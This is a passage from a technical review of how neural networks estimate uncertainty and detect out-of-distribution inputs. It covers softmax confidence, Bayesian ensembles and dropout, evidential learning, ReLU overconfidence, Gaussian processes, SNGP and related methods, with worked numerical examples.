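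González and colleagues repeated the test with features from other layers of the same network. Features from the end of the encoder gave an AUROC of 0.96 on the two other public data sets. Those from the first layers gave 0.81 on the same data sets but 0.21 on the artificially altered scans, so the score usually ranked altered scans as more familiar than the originals. Features from the last layers gave an AUROC of 0.50, and the reported error rates imply that every scan, including the familiar ones, exceeded the threshold.

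Features from one layer of a second network, HighResNet, ranked the scans well, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the threshold rejected every OOD scan. But the reported error rates imply that it also rejected about 94% of the familiar test scans. The likely cause is that the threshold was set on the same scans used to estimate the Gaussian's mean and covariance. A Gaussian fits those scans more closely than new scans from the same source, especially with thousands of features, so the resulting threshold is too strict. Fitting the Gaussian on some familiar scans and setting the threshold on others removes this bias.

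## Building uncertainty into the model

The simplest implicit measure, the highest class probability, accepted 84% of the lung scans from other public data sets. Other implicit measures average over many models, or train a network to output a whole distribution over class probabilities. These measures carry more information than a single probability, but they are not guaranteed to show higher uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs.

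### Why the highest class probability sometimes works

The highest class probability does much better on image benchmarks than it did on the lung scans. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 across data sets and networks, with methods designed to capture uncertainty typically adding only 0.01 to 0.05. Ordinary training must therefore tend to lower this probability on unfamiliar images.

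They trace the effect to two properties of trained classifiers. The first concerns the last layer, which computes the logit of class $c$ as the dot product of the feature vector $z$ and a weight vector $w_c$, so the logit is large when $z$ is long and points in the same direction as $w_c$. Training tends to make the weight vectors about equally long and spread them evenly, so with three classes they point about 120 degrees apart. The features of a familiar input line up with one of these vectors, and an input whose features point between them gets a lower maximum probability.

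The second property is that deep networks keep the features that separate the training classes and discard most others. A picture of a shirt rarely contains the strokes that make up a digit, so a digit classifier usually gives it a short feature vector that points between the classes. For $K$ classes with evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues approximate the highest probability as

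$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $z$ and the nearest weight vector. In a network for three digits, one familiar digit had a feature vector of length 9.0 with $\cos\theta = 0.65$, which gives a probability above 0.999. An item of clothing had a length of 1.5 and $\cos\theta = 0.25$, which gives 0.61. The network's actual output was 0.56.

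Pearce and colleagues tested the importance of the last layer by fixing its weights in several arrangements and training the rest of the network on three digits. Every arrangement classified at least 99% of test digits correctly. The AUROC for detecting images of clothing was 0.99 with evenly spread weights, but 0.70 to 0.74 with three uneven arrangements. They also fed a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns with the highest probabilities were noisy but contained recognisable parts of digits, as expected if the network filters for those features.

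They then studied why OOD detection fails in networks each trained on one of five image collections, with the other four as OOD inputs. A score based on the class probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.884, and a density score based on the same features had 0.926. They attribute this gap of 0.042 to images with unusual features that still get high probabilities, and to ambiguous familiar images that get low ones. If the density estimate is accurate, the remaining 0.074 below a perfect AUROC of 1 comes from OOD images whose features coincide with those of familiar images. No score computed from those features alone could detect such images. The collections were unrelated to each other and contained few ambiguous images, so these figures may not hold for subtler shifts.

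### Averaging over many models

A single network gives one set of probabilities even when many other parameter settings would fit the training data equally well. Bayesian methods average over these settings. The user first chooses a prior $p(\theta)$, which states how plausible each setting $\theta$ is before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the observed labels:

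$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

The result is the posterior, a distribution over parameter settings given the data $D$. The prediction for a new input is the average over this distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose only two toxicity models are possible, and the chemist considers them equally plausible at first. The training labels have probability 0.02 under the first and 0.01 under the second, so their posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If the models give the molecule with the strange ring a 0.9 and a 0.3 chance of being toxic, the averaged prediction is $\frac{2}{3}\times 0.9 + \frac{1}{3}\times 0.3 = 0.7$. The gap between 0.9 and 0.3 indicates epistemic uncertainty.

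No one can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so users draw a manageable number of parameter settings from an approximate posterior and average their predictions. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain those settings.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network with parameters $\hat\theta$. It treats $\hat\theta$ as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian around it:

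$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Lambda^{-1}), \qquad \Lambda = -\nabla^2 \log p(\theta \mid D)\big|_{\theta = \hat\theta}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ measures how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak. If 8 of 10 compounds in a family are toxic and the only parameter is the family's toxicity rate, a flat prior puts the peak at 0.8. The curvature there is $8/0.8^2 + 2/0.2^2 = 62.5$, so the Gaussian has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{62.5}$, or 0.126, which is close to the exact posterior's 0.120. However, about 6% of the Gaussian lies above 1, which is impossible for a rate.

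For a network with a million parameters, $\Lambda$ would have a trillion entries. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the method only to the last layer and simplifies the matrix further. The variance of a logit is then $\phi(x)^T \Sigma\, \phi(x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of that class's weights. This has the same form as the leverage $h(x)$. In linear regression with a flat prior and known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance of a prediction is $\sigma^2 h(x)$, so the explicit and implicit measures rank inputs identically.

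Monte Carlo dropout obtains its settings by switching off units at random. Many networks already do this during training to prevent overfitting. The user keeps dropout on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network many times. Suppose two units contribute 2 and 1 to a logit, for a total of 3 and a probability of 0.953. If each unit drops out half the time and the contributions of the remaining units are doubled, the logit is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4 or 6. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998, which average 0.84. With a dropout rate of 10% and the same weights, the average would be 0.94, so the measured uncertainty depends partly on a rate the user chooses.

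A deep ensemble is a simpler method, in which the user trains several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting points, then averages their predictions and measures how much they differ. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, whereas dropout requires training only one network but running it many times for each input. Schweighofer and colleagues note that researchers widely regard ensemble members as good samples from the posterior, even though the method never calculates the posterior.

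Ensembles can still lack variety. De Mathelin and colleagues trained an ensemble and a dropout network on two interlocking crescents of points. In both cases, the models were limited to nearly straight boundaries between the classes, so they agreed in two corners with no training data. Curved boundaries would also have fitted the points but given different answers in those corners.

A random forest grows each decision tree on a random sample of the training compounds, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. Each split considers only a random subset of the descriptors, which also makes the trees differ. If five trees predict melting temperatures of 48, 50, 52, 61 and 64 °C for a protein, the forest predicts their mean, 55 °C, and their standard deviation is 6.3 °C.

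The spread of predictions across a forest's trees stops growing beyond the edge of the training data. If the heaviest training compound weighs 500 units, every split on weight lies below 500. Two otherwise identical molecules weighing 600 and 6,000 units therefore follow the same branches in every tree and get the same prediction and spread, although a simple range check on weight would reject both.

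### Separating noise from disagreement

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. In bits, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. For $M$ models with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average $\bar p$, the total uncertainty $H(\bar p)$ splits into two parts:

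$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first part is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. The second, mutual information, is how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member is right. It is zero when all members agree and grows as their predictions differ more.

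If one ensemble member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another predicts (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits, so 0.47 bits of the total are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 are epistemic. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
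|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Total entropy alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous molecule from one for which the models' predictions differ. Mutual information is a more natural score for OOD inputs, but it depends on the ensemble members being sensible models. If every tree in a forest grows until each leaf contains a single class, each tree gives a probability of 0 or 1. The aleatoric part of the entropy is then always zero, so the decomposition counts even pure label noise as epistemic uncertainty. Larger leaves with mixed classes reduce this problem.

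Schweighofer and colleagues discuss the more general objection that the average entropy of the members' predictions can be higher or lower than the true noise. If the label is a fair coin flip, the true noise is 1 bit, but two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give an estimate of 0.47 bits. If the label is certain and both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the estimate is 1 bit although the true noise is 0.

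The formula also compares each member with the average prediction, which may not match any plausible model. An alternative is to compare the members with each other using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is 2.54 bits. Averaging over all pairs, including each member with itself, gives an epistemic uncertainty of 1.27 bits instead of 0.53. This version gives disagreement more weight, and it becomes infinite when one member assigns zero probability to a class and another assigns it a positive probability.

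Schweighofer and colleagues compared several such measures on image classifiers, using ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. No measure was best in every case, and the ranking depended on the task, such as detecting OOD inputs or wrong predictions, and on how they sampled the models.

### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

Prior networks are designed to get the same information from a single run of one network. The network outputs the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, instead of outputting a single set. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha$ values. A larger $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution around these averages.

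With two classes, $\alpha = (10, 10)$ and $\alpha = (1, 1)$ both give an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5). The first distribution is concentrated near that prediction, which is appropriate for an ambiguous molecule, while the second is uniform over all toxicity rates, which is appropriate for an unfamiliar one. Both have a total entropy of 1 bit, but the epistemic part is 0.04 bits for the first and 0.28 bits for the second.

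Ordinary training can't teach a network how concentrated its Dirichlet distribution should be. Malinin and Gales show that if $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$ for each logit $z_c$, the average prediction is the usual softmax. Multiplying every $\alpha_c by ten leaves that average unchanged, so the standard loss doesn't determine their sum, $\alpha_0$. They therefore add OOD examples to the training data. The target for a familiar input is a sharp Dirichlet distribution around the correct class, and the target for an OOD input is the flat one, with every $\alpha_c = 1$. The loss measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's Dirichlet distribution and the target.

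Training a network to give flat distributions for unfamiliar inputs requires OOD examples, but nobody has a representative sample of everything a model may encounter. Malinin and Gales suggest using another data set or generating inputs at the edge of the familiar region. A network trained to give flat distributions for one group of unfamiliar molecules may still give sharp ones for another group. The user chooses the target $\alpha_0$ for familiar inputs, so the size of $\alpha_0$ for those inputs does not show how much data supports a prediction.

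Evidential learning uses the same kind of output but usually trains on familiar data alone. The network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" $e_c$ for each class, and $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$. With no evidence, the distribution is flat. A common uncertainty score is $K/\alpha_0$. For two classes, evidence of (8, 0) gives $\alpha = (9, 1)$, an average prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and an uncertainty of 0.2.

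The main criticism is that this "evidence" need not reflect the amount of data. One common loss is the expected log loss under the Dirichlet distribution, which for a correct class $y$ is

$$\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Take a family of compounds of which exactly half are toxic. With $\alpha = (1, 1)$ the average loss is 1.00, with (10, 10) it is 0.72, and it keeps falling towards 0.69 as both values grow. The loss therefore favours ever more evidence, whether the family contains ten compounds or ten thousand. In practice a penalty on evidence stops the growth, so the strength of the penalty largely determines how certain the network appears. The score may still rank OOD inputs well, but its size is hard to interpret as an amount of evidence.

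Training also provides no signal for how much evidence the model should assign to inputs far from familiar data. With an exponential output, $\alpha_0$ grows without limit in any direction where at least one logit keeps rising.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Most modern image classifiers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes such a classifier almost certain of one class.

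The proof relies on the network's function being piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the logits are a linear function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The units divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line can't leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

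From then on, the logit of class $c$ is $\alpha\,(v_c \cdot x) + a_c$, where $v_c$ is the row of $V$ for that class. As $\alpha$ grows, the logit of the class with the largest $v_c \cdot x$ increases relative to the others at a constant rate. For example, if there are two classes with logits $2\alpha - 1$ and $1.5\alpha + 0.5$, the difference is $0.5\alpha - 1.5$, and the first class has a probability of 0.5 at $\alpha = 3$, 0.97 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9998 at $\alpha = 20$. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes the same probability occur at a larger $\alpha$.

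The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which pixel values can't. Even so, the effect appears in images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until each network assigned one class a probability of 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks still assigned one class a probability above 95% for more than 98% of the images.

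Pearce and colleagues consider such cases a poor guide to ordinary OOD images. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to move a point farther out, but brightening a digit's pixels doesn't clearly make it OOD. They estimate that overlapping features cause more of the problem than this kind of extrapolation does. The theorem probably matters more for numerical records, where a blood value entered in the wrong units may be a thousand times too large.

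Averaging over several networks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ulmer and Cinà's *Know Your Limits* (2021) extends the argument to ensembles and dropout. As a single feature grows without bound, the input enters each network's outermost region. If every entry of $V$ is nonzero there, all the logits go to plus or minus infinity and the class probabilities converge to fixed values. So do the highest probability, the variance between members, the entropy and the mutual information.

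Suppose that, for an extreme value of one descriptor, three of five networks give "toxic" a probability of almost 1 and the other two give it almost 0. The average prediction is 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "non-toxic", with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Nearly all of this entropy is mutual information, because each network's own entropy is close to zero. If all five networks favour the same class, the uncertainty is close to zero. In both cases, making the descriptor a hundred times larger barely changes the uncertainty.

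This doesn't prove that an ensemble will miss such inputs. The fixed value can be high if the networks disagree, and Ulmer and Cinà found fewer large areas of constant uncertainty in an ensemble whose training encouraged variety. They cite work suggesting that dropout explores parameters around one solution, while ensemble members often reach several. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the uncertainty settles, and it doesn't cover features that can't grow, such as the bits of a molecular fingerprint. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it holds for GELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs.

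A Bayesian last layer shows the same levelling off. Suppose a network with two classes gives an input a logit with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. The mean alone would give a probability of 0.95, but a standard approximation to the average over the posterior,

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-m/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}\right)},$$

with mean $m$ and variance $v$, gives 0.80. If the features become ten times larger, the mean and standard deviation both rise to 30 and the probability only to 0.83, where it stays. That is far better than near-certainty, but the measure still can't distinguish a distant input from a very distant one.

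### How the prior shapes uncertainty far from the data

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that even exact Bayesian inference can give low uncertainty on OOD inputs, so poor approximations to the posterior may not be the only cause of these failures. In their example, only two models are possible, and they differ at every input. Once the training data rule out one model, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even in regions without training data.

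The choice of prior can have the same effect in a less artificial model. Suppose a quantity follows $f(x) = wx$, where $w$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A chemist measures the quantity once, at $x = 1$, with a noise variance of 0.1. The posterior standard deviation of $f(x)$ is then 0.30 at $x = 1$ but 0 at $x = 0$, where there are no data, because every line in the model passes through the origin. If the chemist adds an intercept with the same prior, so that $f(x) = wx + b$, the same measurement gives a standard deviation of 0.31 at $x = 1$ and 0.72 at $x = 0$, which makes the unmeasured point the more uncertain one.

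In a neural network, the prior over functions depends on both the architecture and the prior over weights. Henning and colleagues studied networks with infinitely wide layers, which allow exact inference because they become Gaussian processes, which a later section covers. For some Gaussian processes, uncertainty starts at the same level for every input and falls only near training points, which is ideal for detecting OOD inputs. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, the starting level varied across inputs, and the remaining uncertainty did not follow the training data well. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly when they sampled the posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. These results show that exact inference does not guarantee good OOD detection, but they cover only low-dimensional problems and don't show how often it fails on images or molecules.

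A prior that is better for prediction may be worse for detecting OOD inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that there is a trade-off between the two. Suppose a chemist builds in the assumption that an effect is proportional to dose. If the assumption is right, the model will correctly predict effects at doses far above those in the training data, and its uncertainty there may be justifiably low. The chemist then can't use that uncertainty to recognise that these doses are new.

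### Training networks to be less certain elsewhere

The most direct fix is to train the network to have low confidence on inputs known to be unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and added the highest log class probability on each of these images to the loss, which pushes the class probabilities on noise to be more equal. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the one that produced the highest confidence and trained on that instead. The table shows the AUROC of the highest class probability for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

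| OOD inputs | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

The error rate on familiar images hardly changed. The benefit extended to house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on, but not to CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10. The underlying problem remained after the repair, because scaling up the noise enough still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

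De Mathelin and colleagues try to increase disagreement between models without OOD examples. They argue that ensembles and Bayesian networks sample too narrow a range of models, because weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and priors centred on zero exclude models with large weights that fit the data just as well. Checking uncertainty on in-distribution validation data doesn't reveal this problem, because methods that agree on those data can differ widely on other inputs.

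Their method, maximum weight entropy, spreads the weights as widely as the training data allow. It starts from a trained network with weights $\bar w$ and gives each weight $w_k$ a random deviation of size $\phi_k$. It then chooses the sizes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(w)\right] - \lambda \sum_k \log \phi_k^2,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the method values spread. For linear regression with squared error, the solution is $\phi_k^2 = \lambda/a_k^2$, where $a_k$ is the root-mean-square size of feature $k$ in the training data. A weight can vary a lot if its feature is nearly always small, because the variation hardly affects the fit.

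Suppose two features have typical sizes of 1 and 0.01, and $\lambda = 0.01$. The standard deviations of their weights are then 0.1 and 10. For a familiar input at (1, 0.01), the prediction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.14. For an OOD input at (1, 1), it is about 10. The same mechanism operates in a deep network, where an OOD input may activate units that were nearly inactive on the training data.

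This version fails when each feature's value is common but the combination is unusual. If two features of typical size 1 are almost always equal, both weights get a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prediction's standard deviation is 0.14 at both the familiar input (1, 1) and the OOD input (1, −1). De Mathelin and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which rotates the weights to follow the main directions of variation in the training data. If the data's typical size along the direction (1, −1) is only 0.01, the standard deviation at (1, −1) rises to about 14. In linear regression, this variance is proportional to leverage if both use the same features, so here too the implicit measure reproduces an explicit one.

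They report that the method ranked among the top three in every configuration of a benchmark with more than thirty competitors. The method assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the true relationship. The user still has to choose $\lambda$. If it is too small, the models hardly vary, and if it is too large, they no longer fit the training data.

More recent work suggests that Bayesian averaging helps most clearly when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four from ordinary networks, using at most 5,000 training images of digits or CIFAR-10 objects. The Bayesian scores detected OOD inputs better than their ordinary counterparts. Some of the new scores average the logits over the posterior before the softmax converts them to probabilities.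 This keeps information about the size of the logits, which the probabilities lose when they are all close to 0 or 1. A small training set leaves more parameter settings plausible, so the average can capture more uncertainty, but the prior also influences the result more.

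## Methods that combine distance with model uncertainty

In linear regression, a Bayesian model's uncertainty ranks inputs in the same order as leverage, an explicit measure. Gaussian processes extend this link between distance and uncertainty to curved relationships, and several kinds of neural network imitate them. Other methods leave the network unchanged and combine its class scores with a distance afterwards.

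### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel $k(x, x')$, which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated before any data are observed. A common choice is $k = \exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs. With this kernel, the function's values are nearly equal at close inputs and nearly independent at distant ones.

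Suppose the function has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere before training, and a chemist measures it at one input, without noise, and gets the value $y$. At distance $d$ from that input, the prediction is $ky$ and its variance is

$$1 - k^2 = 1 - \exp(-d^2).$$

The variance is 0.22 at $d = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $d = 2$. If the measured value was 2, the predictions at these distances are 1.76 and 0.27. Farther away, the prediction and variance approach 0 and 1, their values before any measurement.

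With many training inputs, the variance becomes

$$u(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}(x)^T V\, \mathbf{k}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input. $V$ is the inverse of the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, with any noise variance added to its diagonal. The measured values don't appear in this formula. For a fixed kernel, the variance therefore depends only on where the training inputs lie, just as a distance score does. It is still an implicit measure, because the same kernel values produce the prediction.

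A badly chosen kernel gives misleading variances. The kernel above assumes that correlation fades over a distance of about 1, called the length scale. If the user mistakenly sets the length scale to 4, the variance at $d = 2$ falls from 0.98 to 0.22, which makes an unfamiliar input look familiar. If the length scale is much too short, even inputs close to the training data get a variance near 1. Some kernels don't depend on distance at all. One example is $k(x, x') = xx'$. A Gaussian process with this kernel is the straight line through the origin discussed earlier, whose uncertainty was zero at a point without data.

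A kernel can't account for features that its input representation omits, such as an unusual ring missing from a molecule's substructure counts. For images and text, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* points out that common kernels can't adapt to the structure of high-dimensional data, so plain Gaussian processes tend to predict poorly. A neural network can supply better features, but they may not preserve the distances between inputs that the kernel needs.

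### Distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, define the property that such a network should have. A predictive distribution is distance aware if some summary of its uncertainty, such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{ID}})\big),$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and $d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{ID}})$ is the average squared distance from $x$ to the training data.

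Taken literally, this average is a poor choice. If half the training values are 0 and half are 10, the average squared distance is 50 at 0 but only 25 at 5, in the middle of the gap. A Gaussian process with the kernel above has a variance near zero at 0 and near one at 5, so it fails the definition, although Liu and colleagues present it as the classic model that satisfies the definition. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a later paper on the same method, describes the property more loosely, as uncertainty that varies monotonically with an appropriate distance from the training examples.

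The argument for distance awareness starts from a worst case. Liu and colleagues look for the prediction with the smallest expected loss when the labels outside the training domain are as unfavourable as possible. For several standard losses, the solution is

$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - q(x)\big)\,p_{\text{uniform}}(y),$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain. If a toxicity classifier gives "non-toxic" a probability of 0.93 and the molecule has a 0.3 chance of belonging to the domain, the combined probability is $0.3 \times 0.93 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.63$. Estimating $q(x)$ well requires some idea of how far the molecule is from the training data.

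The worst case can be too pessimistic. If a classifier trained to recognize trucks is given an image of a pickup truck, "truck" is a better answer than an equal probability for every class. The longer paper acknowledges this and excludes such related classes from its analysis.

### Feature collapse

Replacing a network's last layer with a Gaussian process doesn't make the network distance aware if the earlier layers give OOD inputs the same features as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020).

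They illustrate its cause with two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that both have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, so a network can discard $x_2$ and still classify as well as possible. Such a network maps the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to identical learned features.

The network should have kept $x_2$ if it measures something that deserves attention when extreme, such as a blood value, but not if it measures something like the surface temperature of a distant planet. The network can't learn this difference from the training labels, because $x_2$ is irrelevant to the label in both cases. Forcing a network to keep such information may also make classification harder.

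### SNGP

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues changes both the earlier layers and the last one. The earlier layers should satisfy

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x'),$$

where $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. The upper bound prevents small, meaningless changes to an input from moving its features far.

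SNGP applies this constraint to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If the correction changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance, with $c$ below 1, the layer multiplies any distance by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by shrinking the layer's weight matrix according to its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. With $c = 0.5$, one layer at worst halves a distance. But after ten such layers, the distance is only guaranteed to be between 0.001 and 58 times the original, so in a deep network the constraint encourages the layers to preserve distances but doesn't usefully bound the distortion.

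The new last layer approximates a Gaussian process on these features. An exact one would need a matrix with a row and column for every training input, or 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images. SNGP instead turns each feature vector $h$ into $D$ random cosine features,

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(-Wh + b),$$

with fixed random values for $W$ and $b$. The dot product of two such vectors approximates the kernel. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the $D$ cosine features, and the network only has to learn the weights. A Laplace approximation gives the inverse covariance of the weights for class $c$ as

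$$\Sigma_c^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{i,c}(1 - p_{i,c})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^T,$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ for training input $i$. The variance of the logit is $\Phi^T\Sigma_c\Phi$. With 1,024 cosine features, the matrix has about a million entries, however large the training set is.

This variance has the same form as leverage, but the cosine features always have a length of about 1, so it can't rise much above its starting value of 1. Unlike the variance in regression, it also depends on the model's predictions, so it doesn't measure distance alone. For example, a hundred training inputs with identical features reduce the variance for an input with those features to 0.04 if the model gives each a probability of 0.5, but only to 0.50 if it gives each 0.99.

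The longer paper shows why SNGP needs both changes, using two interlocking crescents of points and a separate OOD group. An ordinary network gave the familiar and OOD points similar features. With spectral normalisation alone, the features improved but confidence stayed high away from the data. With a Gaussian process layer alone, confidence stayed high near the OOD group because the features had collapsed. Only the combination lowered confidence away from the crescents. Liu and colleagues report that SNGP outperformed other single-network methods and was competitive with ensembles at classifying images and sorting chatbot requests.

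### Class centres and feature densities

DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with distances to one central point $e_c$ per class:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $W_c$ a learned matrix, $n$ the dimension of the central point and $\sigma$ a length scale. The predicted class is the one with the largest $K_c$, and a low maximum indicates high uncertainty. These values don't have to sum to one, so DUQ can indicate that an input fits none of the classes.

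To counter feature collapse, DUQ penalises the network when its output changes too slowly or too quickly with the input. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs, this penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 0.933. DUQ took almost as long to train as the ensemble, but was about four times faster at prediction. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative, because the penalty doesn't constrain every direction in which an input can change.

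DUQ can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it did not train properly on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until the gradient penalty was replaced with spectral normalisation and its settings were carefully tuned.

DDU keeps the ordinary softmax and uses spectral normalisation to preserve distances. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. Gillis and Trappenberg describe low density under these Gaussians as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and high softmax entropy as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. An ambiguous but familiar molecule should have high density and high entropy, while the molecule with the strange ring should have low density, whatever its entropy.

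### Performance under gradual shift

Most tests of these methods measure how well they detect OOD inputs. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the methods' uncertainty estimates still help identify errors as the images gradually change. They call this calibration, which usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, but they measured how well uncertainty ranks wrong predictions above right ones.

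They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. One test set for these networks contained real street photographs (Cityscapes) damaged in the same ways, and the other contained scenes from a driving simulator (CARLA) with a lower sun and added rain. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions.

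| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU (density) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DUQ failed to train on the other three tasks. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy, although it does slightly worse on CARLA. DDU's density did worse than softmax entropy everywhere, and was worse than guessing on CARLA.

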